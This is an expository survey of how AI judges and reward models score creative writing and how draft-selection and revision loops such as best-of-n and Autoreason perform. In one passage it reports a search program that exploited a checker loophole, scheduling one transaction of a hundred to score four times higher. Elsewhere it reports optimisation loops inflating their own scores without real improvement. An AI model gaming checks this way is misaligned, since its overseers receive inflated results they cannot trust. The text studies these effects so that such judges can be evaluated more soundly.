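In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) trained judges this way on stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people respond to prompts and vote on the results. Raw votes are a poor measure of quality because earlier stories have longer to collect them, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the more popular story had appeared later. They also required at least ten votes per story and a clear gap in votes between the two. The longer story was still more popular in 65% of these pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted which story was more popular.

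The cleaning left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing, and it helped more than keeping the extra data would have. Without the timing rule, a small judge's accuracy levelled off at 65% even with many more pairs. Without the length rule, its accuracy reached 70%, but the judge strongly preferred longer stories.

The best trained judge agreed with the votes 78% of the time, compared with 73% for the best untrained one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Training took at most a day on eight GPUs. The untrained judges were all models from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

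The trained judge did much worse on new material. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the judge picked the best and worst for each prompt. These pairs should have been easy to tell apart, but 46 crowd workers preferred the judge's top pick in only 56.4% of comparisons. That is only slightly better than chance, though Fein and colleagues present it as confirmation that the judge works on new stories. The judge was trained on human-written stories and Reddit users' votes, whereas this test used machine-written stories and crowd workers. For a project that will use the judge on machine-written drafts, 56.4% is a more relevant figure than 78%.

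### Learning from edits

Two stories that respond to the same prompt can differ in plot, tone and length, so a vote between them doesn't show what the reader liked. An edit is more informative because most of the text stays the same. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained judges on 1,000 machine-written paragraphs, each paired with a version that a trained writer had edited. Some judges learned to prefer the edited version, some learned to predict a quality score from 1 to 10 for each version, and some learned both. The best judge learned both and was built on ModernBERT-Large, a small text-reading model.

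The trained judge averaged 74.3% accuracy across five datasets containing 4,729 judgements, compared with 64.3% for OpenAI's o3 and 40.9% for GPT-4o. Pangram, a program for detecting AI-generated text, reached 65.0%, more than any of the language models that hadn't been trained for the task. It did so by identifying the machine-written text in pairs where experts had preferred the human one, and was close to chance on other pairs. Comparisons between human and machine writing also raised the trained judge's average. It was right 99.8% of the time on one dataset of these, but only 72.6% on paragraphs before and after editing, and 67.3% when people had written both texts.

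A test with nine professional writers better shows the judge's practical value. For each of 100 drafts, a model produced 20 edited versions. Three of the writers blindly ranked the original, a random edit and the judge's favourite. The judge left out edits that it scored below the original. Its preferences matched the writers' 66% of the time, or 72.2% when its scores differed by more than one point. An individual writer agreed with it only 55% of the time when its scores differed by half a point or less, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. The size of the gap therefore shows when to trust the judge and when to ask the editor.

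Many editors already have this kind of data in their tracked changes, and a magazine could realistically have a thousand edited paragraphs. Because editors usually cut, a judge may learn only that shorter is better. Adding pairs in which the editor restored a passage, or rejected someone else's cut, would help prevent this.

### Judges that fail on another audience's preferences

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 1,133 prompts, each with one preferred story and three others, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. GPT-4o was the best existing judge, at 66.3%, and the best model Xia and colleagues trained reached 75.0%. The edit-based judge scored 24.0%.

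The edit-based judge may still be useful, because the test labels came from a different source. For most prompts, four language models voted on the best story and people then checked the result. People ranked the stories themselves only when the models strongly disagreed. A judge with typical language-model tastes would do well on such a test. The training data had a similar slant, since a language model had chosen the winner in more than half of the roughly 100,000 pairs. Of the rest, 30,000 paired a human story with a version that a language model had deliberately damaged, 10,000 compared two machine-written continuations, one of which drew on the human author's, and roughly 6,000 came from readership figures on a Chinese literary site.

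The same judge can look good or bad depending on whose preferences it has to predict.

| Judge | Learned from | Result on similar preferences | Result on other preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues' best | Reddit votes | 78% | 48% on expert edits |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues' best | Expert edits | 73% | 51% on crowd votes |
| GPT-4o | General training only | 66% on Xia and colleagues' stories, where chance is 25% | 38% on expert edits |

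All the figures except GPT-4o's 66% are for pairwise comparisons, where chance is 50%. None of these judges has learned what good writing is in general, so a ready-made reward model is risky to use unless its training data came from people like the target evaluator.

*Beyond Correctness* found that accuracy also varied between genres, with some judges doing well on poetry and badly on scripts. Small samples explain part of this variation. Accuracy ranged most widely on Chinese poetry, from 18.2% to 81.8%, but those percentages fit a sample of 11 pairs, which would mean the worst judge got two right and the best got nine. Still, a judge that does well on advertisements should be tested separately on short stories.

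### Do written reasons help?

The evidence seems contradictory on whether judges work better when they write out their reasons before choosing. Fein and colleagues found that training a judge to write reasons lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%. *Beyond Correctness* reports that reward models that reason reached 81.8%, compared with 52.7% for conventional ones, and concludes that judging creative work may require explicit reasoning. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that adding reasons to the training data helped.

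| | Fein and colleagues | *Beyond Correctness* | Chakrabarty and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | Reddit votes | Trained annotators | Mostly experts |
| Texts | Stories by people | Texts by 20 AI models | Human and machine-written |
| What differed | The reasons | The whole model | The reasons |
| Who wrote the reasons | GPT-4.1 in training, then the judge | The judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in training |
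| Without reasons | 78% | 46.8–62.6% in English | 57.6% |
| With reasons | 72% | 56.8%, 62.5% and 81.8% in English | 67.3–70.2% |

The claim in *Beyond Correctness* has the weakest support. Only one model scored 81.8%, and only on English texts. The other two reasoning models did no better than the best conventional one, and because the models were trained differently, reasoning may not explain the gap. Reasoning also gave no advantage among 14 language models that weren't trained as judges. On the same English test, OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1%, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't reason before answering, scored 68.7%. Length may also have helped some judges. Even after the researchers' length check, the preferred English texts varied in length about three times as much as the rejected ones. Two of the conventional models also have almost identical English results in every genre, which looks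 like a copying error.

The other two studies are better evidence because they compared similar models trained with and without reasons, but they still disagree. Most of the improvement that Chakrabarty and colleagues found from reasons came from two datasets that include pairs of human and machine writing. On expert edits, reasons added only 2 to 3 points. The reasons may mainly have taught the judge to recognise machine prose, which would not help on LitBench, where people wrote all the stories. The best judge in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study was the small ModernBERT model, which used no reasons.

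The source of the reasons may matter too. GPT-4.1, which wrote them for LitBench, matched the votes only 70.2% of the time when it judged the stories itself. A judge trained to imitate its explanations scored only slightly higher, at 72%. GPT-4.1 could produce a plausible reason for any vote, but it had no access to the voters' actual reasons. Neither study used reasons from the people whose preferences the judge was learning. An editor who adds a sentence explaining each decision would provide better material, though her explanations may be inaccurate too.

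For now, the sensible default is a judge that gives only a verdict, compared on the same test with one that also gives its reasoning. The reasoning helps people diagnose errors even if it doesn't improve accuracy. Whether a reasoning judge stays accurate when a model trains against it is a separate question.

### Checking the judge against the editor

A rubric and a reward model can be compared on the same test, which should consist of choices by the target evaluator. For the magazine, 200 realistic pairs of openings is a reasonable number, and none of them should have been used to write the rubric, pick examples or train the model. The data should be split by story, not by pair. If one version of the lighthouse opening is in the training set and another is in the test set, the judge may do well because it was trained on that story.

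Suppose the judge agrees with the editor on 148 of the 200 pairs, or 74%. With this many pairs, its true accuracy is probably between 68% and 80%. How good that is depends on how consistent she is. If she judges 100 of the pairs again two weeks later and gives the same verdict on 80, no judge can be expected to match her every time.

Her 80% is not quite the ceiling, though, because both of her verdicts contain noise, while a perfect judge would have none. If she is equally unsure about every pair, and each verdict matches her lasting preference with probability q, then

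agreement with herself = q² + (1 − q)²

An agreement of 0.80 gives q = 0.89, so a judge that perfectly predicted her preferences would match 89% of her verdicts. If she is certain about 60% of the pairs and chooses at random on the rest, the ceiling is 80%. The true ceiling lies between these figures. A judge that matches 74% of her verdicts is therefore 6 to 15 points below it, although it is 26 points below 100%.

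It also helps to compare the judge with rules that ignore the writing. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested judges' rubric verdicts against human labels. On one dataset, giving every reply the same grade matched 60.0% of the labels, more than any of three inexpensive language models did. On another, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched 68.1%, about as many as the language models did. For openings, the obvious rules are "choose the longer draft" and "choose the newer draft", and a judge that barely beats them has learned very little.

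A second language model is a poor substitute for the editor in this test. On criteria with graded levels, such as a scale from 1 to 5, Rao and Callison-Burch found that AI judges agreed with one another more than with people. When Jev, a classifier built for such decisions, made its most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. Larger models from the same companies made the same errors. Some of these apparent errors may be noise in the human labels.

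The errors show what to fix. Suppose the editor in the example chose the longer opening in 100 pairs and the shorter one in the other 100.

| Editor's choice | Judge agreed | Judge disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Longer opening | 88 | 12 |
| Shorter opening | 60 | 40 |

In 40 of the 52 errors, the judge chose the longer opening, so it has a length bias that can't be seen in the overall 74%. The same table is worth making for ornate against plain prose, for each genre, and for human against machine writing. Next, the editor can rejudge the 52 pairs, mixed with 52 on which she and the judge agreed, without seeing her earlier verdicts or the judge's. If she changes her mind on many of the errors but few of the other pairs, those errors were mostly close calls. The errors on which she makes the same choice again are worth reading individually, because they may suggest a missing criterion.

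Once someone has changed the judge in response to these errors, the 200 pairs no longer give a fair estimate of its accuracy. The new version should be compared with the old one on a second set of pairs that nobody has looked at. The judge will also need retesting as the drafts improve, because the new writing will be unlike anything in its original test. Ye and Benton (2026) build this into their method for creative writing and other tasks that are hard to supervise. They optimise against a judge based on a small amount of expert feedback, stop when further optimisation no longer helps, and then collect new feedback on the latest outputs to update the judge.

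## Selecting drafts when the scores are noisy

The easiest way to use a judge is *best-of-n selection*, in which a model writes n drafts of the opening and the judge picks the one to keep. Even a good judge will often pick the wrong draft, so it helps to estimate beforehand how much improvement to expect and how much of the winner's score to believe.

### How much best-of-n gains

A draft's true quality here means the editor's lasting opinion of it. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of σ across drafts and a correlation of ρ with the judge's score. If quality and score are both normally distributed and linearly related, a draft that scores z standard deviations above average is expected to be better than average by ρ × z × σ. With a correlation of 0.3, a draft that scores two standard deviations above average is expected to be only 0.6 standard deviations better than average in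 quality.

Best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring draft, so z is the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, write its expected value as κ, which is about 1.03 for four drafts and 1.77 for sixteen. So

expected gain = ρ × κ × σ

The table gives the gain in standard deviations of quality.

| Drafts | κ | Gain with a correlation of 0.3 | Gain with a correlation of 0.6 |
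|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.53 | 1.06 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.62 | 1.24 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.70 | 1.41 |

With the weaker judge, going from 4 drafts to 16 raises the gain from 0.31 to 0.53. Keeping 4 drafts but doubling the judge's correlation raises it to 0.62, which the weaker judge would need 32 drafts to match. The spread σ matters just as much. If the model writes sixteen near-copies of a lighthouse opening, no judge can improve the result much by choosing among them. Asking for different narrators or starting points can help, provided the average draft doesn't get worse.

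The formula assumes the drafts are independent attempts at the same brief, and ρ has to be the correlation measured across those attempts. A perfect judge has a correlation of 1, so the formula predicts a judge with a correlation of 0.27 will achieve 27% of the possible gain. Landesberg measured 21% for such a judge, probably in part because many of its scores were tied.

The straight-line assumption is the most doubtful, especially for the highest scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compared the quality scores of 8,192 responses per prompt with a normal distribution and found systematic departures, particularly at the extremes. *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that the result of best-of-n depends only on the average true quality at each rank of the judge's scores. More drafts push the winner into higher ranks, so if quality drops among the very highest scores,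 adding drafts eventually makes the result worse. Suppose one opening in fifty is so ornate that the editor hates it, but the judge scores it above all the others. An opening like this wins 8% of the time with 4 drafts, 28% with 16 and 73% with 64.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with computer programs in *Evolution or Illusion?*. The checker for one scheduling task did not verify that a schedule included every transaction. In two of 40 independent runs, one method produced a program that scheduled one transaction and skipped the other 99. A single run would probably have missed this loophole, but because of it, the best of the 40 scored more than four times as high as any earlier result.

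### The winner's curse

The highest-scoring draft tends to be worse than its score suggests, which statisticians call the *winner's curse*. Suppose the scores of 16 drafts average 6.0 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the winner will score 7.77. If each score is the draft's quality plus independent noise, the fraction of the winner's lead over the average that reflects quality is the square of the correlation between score and quality. With a correlation of 0.3, that fraction is 9%, so the winner's expected quality is about 6.16.

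With 4 drafts, the winner would score 7.03 and have a true quality of about 6.09. Going from 4 drafts to 16 adds 0.74 to the winning score but only 0.07 to the quality of the chosen draft. This happens even with an unbiased judge, because taking the highest score favours drafts whose noise happened to be positive. Hu and Tang point out that geneticists call the same calculation the breeder's equation. They use it to predict how much of the advantage of selected parents will appear in their offspring.

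### When to accept a revision

In a keep-or-discard loop, the new draft is a revision of the incumbent, and the obvious rule is to accept it if it scores higher. This rule ignores the fact that most revisions of a good draft make it worse. Suppose the average revision changes quality by μ, the true effects of revisions have a variance of s², and the measurement error has a variance of e². If both are normally distributed and independent, the best estimate of a revision's true effect is

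estimate = μ + s² / (s² + e²) × (measured gain − μ)

The estimate is above zero only if

measured gain > −μe² / s²

If the true effects of revisions have mean μ = −0.2 and variance s² = 0.25, and the measurement error has variance e² = 0.49, a revision needs a measured gain above 0.39 for its estimated true effect to be positive. A revision with a measured gain of 0.3 has an estimated true effect of −0.03. Averaging four independent measurements cuts the error variance to about 0.12 and the required gain to about 0.10, so the same measured gain of 0.3 gives an estimated true effect of 0.14. Four calls to one judge in one session don't count as independent measurements.

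The next table shows how each rule would perform with these numbers.

| Measurements per revision | Accept if the gain is above | Revisions accepted | Average real gain per revision tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 41% | 0.031 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 25% | 0.042 |
| 4 | 0 | 37% | 0.081 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 31% | 0.083 |

Choosing the right threshold for accepting a revision helps noticeably when the measurement is poor, but hardly at all when it is good. Measuring each revision four times doubles the gain per revision but quadruples the number of judgements. If revisions take almost no effort to write and most of the effort goes into judging them, it can be better to try more revisions and measure each one once, using a higher threshold.

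A pilot study can estimate the missing numbers, μ and s². Several judges might compare each of 50 typical revisions with its original. The average measured gain estimates μ, and the variance of the measured gains minus the error variance estimates s². But both values change as drafts improve, since a rough first draft is easier to improve than a polished one. The rule also considers only one decision at a time, whereas a system such as Autoreason makes many.

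### What happens over a whole run

Hu and Tang studied long runs in which small language models rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions by type, sorting messages from bank customers, or solving school maths problems. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the program scored them on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items that it reused throughout. The greedy loops kept the best new version whenever it scored higher than the current one. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 items that the loops never used. In separate runs they scored every new version this way, and only 4% to 39% of those written after the first round were improvements.

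The main study used eight runs per setting, with hypotheses fixed in advance. The table shows, in percentage points, the average real gain in accuracy and how far the final score on the selection set exceeded held-out accuracy.

| Task | Real gain, 16 items | Excess score, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Excess score, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question types, smaller model | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
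| Question types, larger model | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| Bank messages | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| Maths problems | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On the bank messages, the 16-item loops' own scores rose by 12.5 points although the instructions had not improved. A newer model had the same problem when it started from an already competent instruction, which is probably closer to the position of an editor who starts with a decent opening. With 16 items, its loops' own scores rose by an average of 14.8 and 11.7 points on the two sorting tasks, but held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2 points.

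Stricter acceptance rules did not help. Hu and Tang tried a version of the threshold above, with the numbers taken from a pilot. They also tried choosing the best rewrite on half of the selection set and accepting it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 items, these rules averaged 2.1 and 1.6 points below greedy acceptance. Those differences could be due to chance, but a large benefit is unlikely. A conventional significance test accepted so few rewrites that it lost 7.4 and 12.3 points on the question-sorting tasks.

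The threshold had worked for single decisions on fresh items, where it gained 0.77 points per decision over greedy acceptance. Reusing the selection set across rounds may explain the difference. If the current draft won partly by luck, it keeps its inflated score on those items, and a challenger has to beat that score. This already acts as a threshold, so adding another may reject real improvements. Hu and Tang call the effect lock-in, but their experiments do not isolate it. In a small comparison with three runs per condition, the loop accepted twice as many rewrites when it drew new items every round, but its final gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3.

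This complicates the earlier advice to rescore the incumbent alongside every challenger. Rescoring is still fairer, but the incumbent loses the accidental protection of a lucky old score. An explicit threshold for replacing the incumbent is therefore probably more important in a loop that rescores.

All of these tasks had right answers, and most of the error came from using a small sample of items, so the sizes of the gaps can't be applied to stories. But repeatedly keeping the highest of several noisy scores still inflates the best recorded score, whatever causes the noise. More independent judgements reduce this inflation, but not any bias in the judgements.

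### A search for recipes

In *Recipes for Creativity*, Anderson, Verhoef and Zohrehvand (2026) applied this kind of search to a creative task. They adapted FunSearch, a method first used on mathematical problems, to write entries for the 2024 Pillsbury Bake-Off, an American cooking contest. FunSearch gives a language model some of the best candidates so far and has it write a new one. It keeps several separate groups of candidates, called islands, so that one early success doesn't take over the search. Each recipe had to include exactly one Pillsbury product and take less than 30 minutes to prepare, and the program discarded any that broke these rules before scoring the rest.

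A language model scored the remaining recipes out of 5 during the search. The recipe itself counted for 70% of the score, on criteria such as taste and crowd appeal, and an accompanying story counted for 30%. Afterwards, four models rated the best recipe from each run for creativity, also out of 5. Repeated search raised the search score from 4.00 after a single round to 4.71, but the creativity rating stayed near 4.1. In the comparison of longer searches, creativity averaged 3.92 after 5 rounds, 3.84 after 15 and 3.93 after 30.

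The winner's curse probably accounts for some of the rise inside the loop, but the two scores also measured different things. As Anderson and colleagues say, the judge in the loop was not optimising for creativity as the final judges defined it. The recipes may really have improved by the contest's criteria, but without a separate check against the same criteria, we can't tell how much of the 0.71 was luck.

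Anderson and colleagues also compared two sizes of judge inside the loop. Recipes chosen by the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.16 higher for creativity than those chosen by the larger one, with 17 billion. This is surprising because the larger model was also one of the four final judges and should have favoured its own choices. But the effect was small, and judge size and the randomness of the writing model together explained only about 2% of the variation in scores. The result is weak evidence for using smaller judges, but it is a reason to test a cheap judge before paying for an expensive one.

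Nobody cooked or tasted any of the recipes. Models did all the final scoring and rated the generated recipes above 30 human contest entries, which averaged 3.64, but they scored the real winning recipe higher for originality than the generated ones. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to doubt the models' overall preference. In that study, people found human and machine-written stories largely indistinguishable in quality, while a model judge strongly favoured the machine-written ones, even though it had no information about who wrote them.

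### Keeping several drafts alive

A loop that keeps only the best-scoring draft can get stuck with one that scored well by luck. *Population search* keeps many drafts and produces new ones by changing or combining them. The idea is older than language models. Zhao and colleagues describe their system as an automated form of interactive evolution, in which people used to score each generation of creative work.

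*StorySpark* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses population search to develop story premises. The system builds a premise in five steps: background, main character, event, ending and twist. At each step, a model writes several options for every partial premise, then rewrites some and merges others using a judge's comments. The judge scores each option separately for fascination, completeness and originality. To choose which options to continue, the system ranks an option lower if another scores at least as high on all three and higher on at least one, rather than averaging the scores. An original but incomplete idea can therefore be kept long enough for a later step to complete it.

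Quotas preserve variety. After the main-character step, for example, every background keeps at least two characters, and the remaining places go to the highest-scoring characters left, whatever their background. With the default settings, one theme yields 288 finished premises after about 1,600 scores for partial ones, so this method needs a judge that uses little compute per score.

The model judge that guided the search gave StorySpark's premises an average of 86.2 out of 100, against 85.0 for the best alternative. Scores from GPT-5.2, which played no part in the search, showed almost the same gap. Four people also rated 20 premises per method from 1 to 5, and StorySpark averaged 3.30 against 3.20 for the older method it builds on. They rated its premises as more original (3.12 against 2.66) but slightly less fascinating (2.70 against 2.90). With so few premises, the overall difference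 could easily be due to chance. The human test also left out the method that the model judges ranked second, a prompt with a few example premises.

A simpler way to keep variety is to start several independent searches and take the best result. Oved and colleagues ran three search methods 40 times each, for 200 rounds, and calculated the best combination of starts and rounds for a given budget. On one task with a tenth of the full budget, one method did best with 4 starts of 196 rounds, and another with 36 starts of 22 rounds. On a different task, the method that ranked last with one start ranked first with 40. These tasks involved programs and mathematics, and the best split varied too much to suggest a rule for stories. But several short runs on the same brief would at least show whether a single long run is still improving in its later rounds.

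### Spending the judging budget

Suppose the budget allows 40 judgements for one opening, and scores have the variances from the earlier worked example: 1.0 for quality, 0.6 for a judge's leaning, 0.4 for the session effect and 1.0 for noise. The judges' leanings are independent, and each judge scores every draft it sees in one session. The best-of-n formula gives the first four results below, in standard deviations of quality. The last is a numerical estimate for a two-round plan.

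| Plan | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| 4 drafts, ten judges each | 0.94 |
| 10 drafts, four judges each | 1.26 |
| 20 drafts, two judges each | 1.32 |
| 40 drafts, one judge | 1.25 |
| 24 drafts, one judge, then four new judges for the top four | about 1.5 |

The two-round plan does best because it avoids careful judging of drafts that are probably too weak to be chosen. The final choice uses the average of all five scores for each finalist. The advantage would be smaller if the judges had similar tastes. If only one judge is available, and only for one session, scoring 40 drafts once (1.25) is better than scoring 20 drafts twice (1.18).

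For larger batches, the cut can be repeated several times. *AdaEva* (2026) describes this method, *successive halving*, in which each round drops a fixed share of the candidates, starting with the weakest, and evaluates the rest more thoroughly. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, tested a version on programs that direct a language model's work on tasks such as question answering. Their method evaluated the first ten programs on all 300 test items and later ones on only 60. At the end, it cut the programs to 30, 15, 8 and finally one, using more items each time.

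This took about half as many evaluations as testing every program in full, and average scores were slightly higher with both search methods (0.708 against 0.697, and 0.723 against 0.709). With only three runs per setting, the higher scores may be luck, but the saving in evaluations seems real. Leaving out the final selection lowered the average by 0.017. Putting all the effort into final selection was much worse, with averages of 0.678 and 0.640, because the search then had no feedback to guide it. A loop that works on story openings therefore needs some judgements throughout the search and some kept for the final selection.

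The finalists should also face the same judges, under the same instructions. If A and B are the scores of two drafts, then

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

Anything that shifts two drafts' scores equally cancels out when the scores are compared. Luo and colleagues replayed earlier searches and found that testing programs on different random items put 62.6% of close pairs in the right order. Using the same random items for every program raised this to 64.9%, and choosing those shared items for how well they had separated earlier programs raised it to 73.2%.

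Drafts whose scores vary more need more judgements. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) assigns calls to the judge model in proportion to the variance of each item's scores. If three finalists have noise variances of 1, 1 and 4, they receive 2, 2 and 8 of 12 calls. Because the variances are unknown at first, the method begins with a few calls for every item. In tests on chatbot answers, it needed almost half as many calls as the closest practical alternative to keep the largest error equally small. Because it aims to score every item accurately, it is best used after screening, when only drafts that might win remain.

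*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the problem to judges with different prices. If noise is the only concern, the best judge is the one with the lowest variance multiplied by price. For example, if one judge has twice the noise variance of another but a third of the price, three calls to it cost the same as one call to the other, and their average has two-thirds of the variance. But averaging doesn't remove bias, so a judge that strongly favours ornate writing is a bad choice however cheap it is.

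The score used to select a draft should never be reported as its result. This applies even when new judges choose among the finalists, because the winner is partly the draft that those judges happened to overrate. Someone not previously involved should judge the winner alongside the opening that the project started with. Adding a draft picked at random from the same batch shows how much selection contributed. Chakrabarty and colleagues used this design in their test with professional writers.

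Hu and Tang tested such an audit by scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used. In the loops with 16 selection items, the audit used a tenth of the evaluation budget, removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The real gain averaged only 6.2 points, so even an unbiased audit can be too small to show whether one run worked. If someone reruns the loop until the audit gives a good result, the audit becomes part of the selection, and the project needs new judges for its final report.

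## Revising by critique and knowing when to stop

Selection can only return a draft the model has already written. To improve on the best one, a model can list its faults and rewrite it. In the basic loop, a writer produces a draft, a critic describes what is wrong with it, and the writer revises it before the critic reads it again. The critique shows the writer what to change, which a score of 6.4 does not. For the lighthouse opening, the critic might object that readers don't learn why the narrator has come until the last sentence, and the writer could then move the reason earlier.

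The best-known version is Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues published in 2023. One model writes the draft, critiques it and rewrites it, without extra training. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, counts seven calls for three rounds (one draft, three critiques and three rewrites). Most of the benefit comes in the early rounds. *ModeX* (2026) stops Self-Refine after four rounds because performance has usually levelled off by then. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, had three models improve programs for 50 coding tasks, and most of the gains in speed and memory use came in the first three or four of ten rounds.

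Hammar and colleagues could test every program and keep the best one so far. A story has no such tests, and in the simplest loop each revision replaces the previous draft whether or not the revision is better.

### How repeated revision damages a draft

SHL0MS blames the damage on the instructions. A model told to find problems will nearly always report some, even in a good draft, and the writer then fixes faults that don't exist. Each fix tends to add an explanation, a qualification or a new section, so the draft's scope grows with every pass. A model told to revise rarely replies that the draft should stay as it is. If the average revision makes a draft worse by 0.2 points, as in the earlier example of an acceptance threshold, accepting every revision lowers its score by 3 points in 15 passes.

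In SHL0MS's tests, repeated revision made some documents much longer and others much shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly criticised and rewrote an incident report and a policy memo with limits of 500 to 600 words, and produced drafts of 1,467 to 2,773 words. Claude Haiku 3.5, a weaker model, deleted more on each pass. After 15 passes, it had cut a startup pitch from 345 words to 102 and a policy memo from 331 to 137. A project should therefore watch for drafts getting shorter as well as longer.

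Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, tested whether models leave their answers alone when they should. Five models and a group of people read film reviews and estimated the 1-to-10 rating that went with each. They then saw their answers again and could change them. Every model's squared error rose, by 5% to 29%, while the people's fell by 18% on average. The models changed wrong answers at least three times as often as right ones on maths questions, but were about as likely to change a right answer as a wrong one on the film ratings.

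The comparison slightly favours the people, because they started with larger errors than any of the models and finished at about the same level. Everyone was also instructed to agree or disagree with the earlier answer, which encourages changes. When Tao and colleagues told the models to revise only if they found a specific error, the models made far fewer changes and lost less accuracy. Estimating a rating is also very different from rewriting a story. But if a model can't tell which of its own subjective judgements are wrong, it may also be unable to tell which of its sentences are wrong.

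With careful instructions, a newer model can revise a text and then largely stop changing it. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine learning papers ten times each. The prompt told it to preserve the content, make only genuine improvements and leave good sentences unchanged. At temperature zero, the first pass changed about 6% of the text on average and the tenth only 0.03%. Every abstract went through at least one pass unchanged, typically by the third. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared versions of ten abstracts and chose the final version every time.

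These were published abstracts with fixed content, so they had little room to drift, and no person judged the results. A text stops changing when the model produces no more criticisms of it, but the editor may still find it dull.

### How Autoreason works

Autoreason, which SHL0MS published in April 2026 through the AI company Nous Research, allows every pass to end with the current draft unchanged. A critic lists the draft's problems without suggesting fixes. A writer then revises the draft, given the task and the critique, and every change has to address one of the listed problems. A third call combines the best parts of the current draft and the revision into a synthesis, without knowing which is newer.

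Three judges rank the incumbent, the revision and the synthesis. Each role runs in a new conversation, so the judges haven't seen the critique, and they see the drafts in random order under random labels. The rankings are combined by Borda count, with 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third. The draft with the most points becomes the incumbent for the next pass, and the existing incumbent wins ties. The loop stops when the same incumbent has won two passes in a row.

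Suppose the incumbent is an opening set in a lighthouse, in which the narrator climbs the stairs without saying why. The critic complains that her purpose is unclear and that two sentences describe the same fog. The revision explains that she wants her brother's logbook and cuts both sentences about the fog. The synthesis keeps one of those sentences and has her notice the logbook without explaining it. The judges rank the three versions as follows.

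| | Incumbent | Revision | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 2nd (2 points) | 3rd (1) | 1st (3) |
| Judge 2 | 1st (3) | 2nd (2) | 3rd (1) |
| Judge 3 | 2nd (2) | 3rd (1) | 1st (3) |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 7 |

The tie rule keeps the incumbent, although two of the three judges preferred the synthesis. The next pass produces a new critique, revision and synthesis. If the incumbent wins again, the loop stops. If a challenger wins, it becomes the incumbent and needs two wins of its own.

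This loop would eventually stop even if all three judges ranked the drafts at random. The incumbent would win about 40% of passes, and it would take about nine passes on average to win twice in a row. When SHL0MS ran five business-writing tasks three times each with Claude Sonnet 4, the loop stopped after an average of 7.3 passes. The judges were probably not guessing, but stopping is weak evidence that a run's last draft is good.

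SHL0MS chose to stop after two wins in a row, having compared other stopping points in 17 runs. After a single win, a later challenger nearly always replaced the incumbent. About a quarter of the runs never reached three wins in a row, and about half never reached four. Asking the judges to reason step by step before ranking cut one task from about 15 passes to 5. Stopping sooner saves calls but does not necessarily produce a better document.

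### What the tests found

SHL0MS compared Autoreason with four simpler loops, each run for 15 passes. One made minimal changes, one had only the instruction "Improve this document", one used a harsh critic, and one wrote a critique and then revised, much like Self-Refine. A panel of seven model judges ranked the finished documents, again by Borda count. With five documents, scores can range from 7 to 35. The Haiku tests also included the unrevised draft, which raises the maximum to 42.

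| Writer | Task | Autoreason | Critique and revise | Best of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 3.5 | Average of three tasks | 42 of 42 | 16.3 | Unrevised draft, 33.7 |
| Sonnet 4 | Average of five open-ended tasks | 27.8 of 35 | 22.4 | Harsh critic, 22.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Design for a notification system | 7 of 35 | 31 | "Improve this", 30 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 500-word startup pitch | 30 of 35 | 10 | "Improve this", 27 |
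| Sonnet 4.6 | 600-word incident report | 26 of 35 | 12 | Minimal changes, 30 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 500-word policy memo | 31 of 35 | 14 | Minimal changes, 27 |

With Haiku 3.5, every judge put Autoreason first on every task. After fifteen rounds, the judges scored all four ordinary revision loops below the unrevised draft on average. Only one loop beat the draft, on one task, by 32 points to 31.

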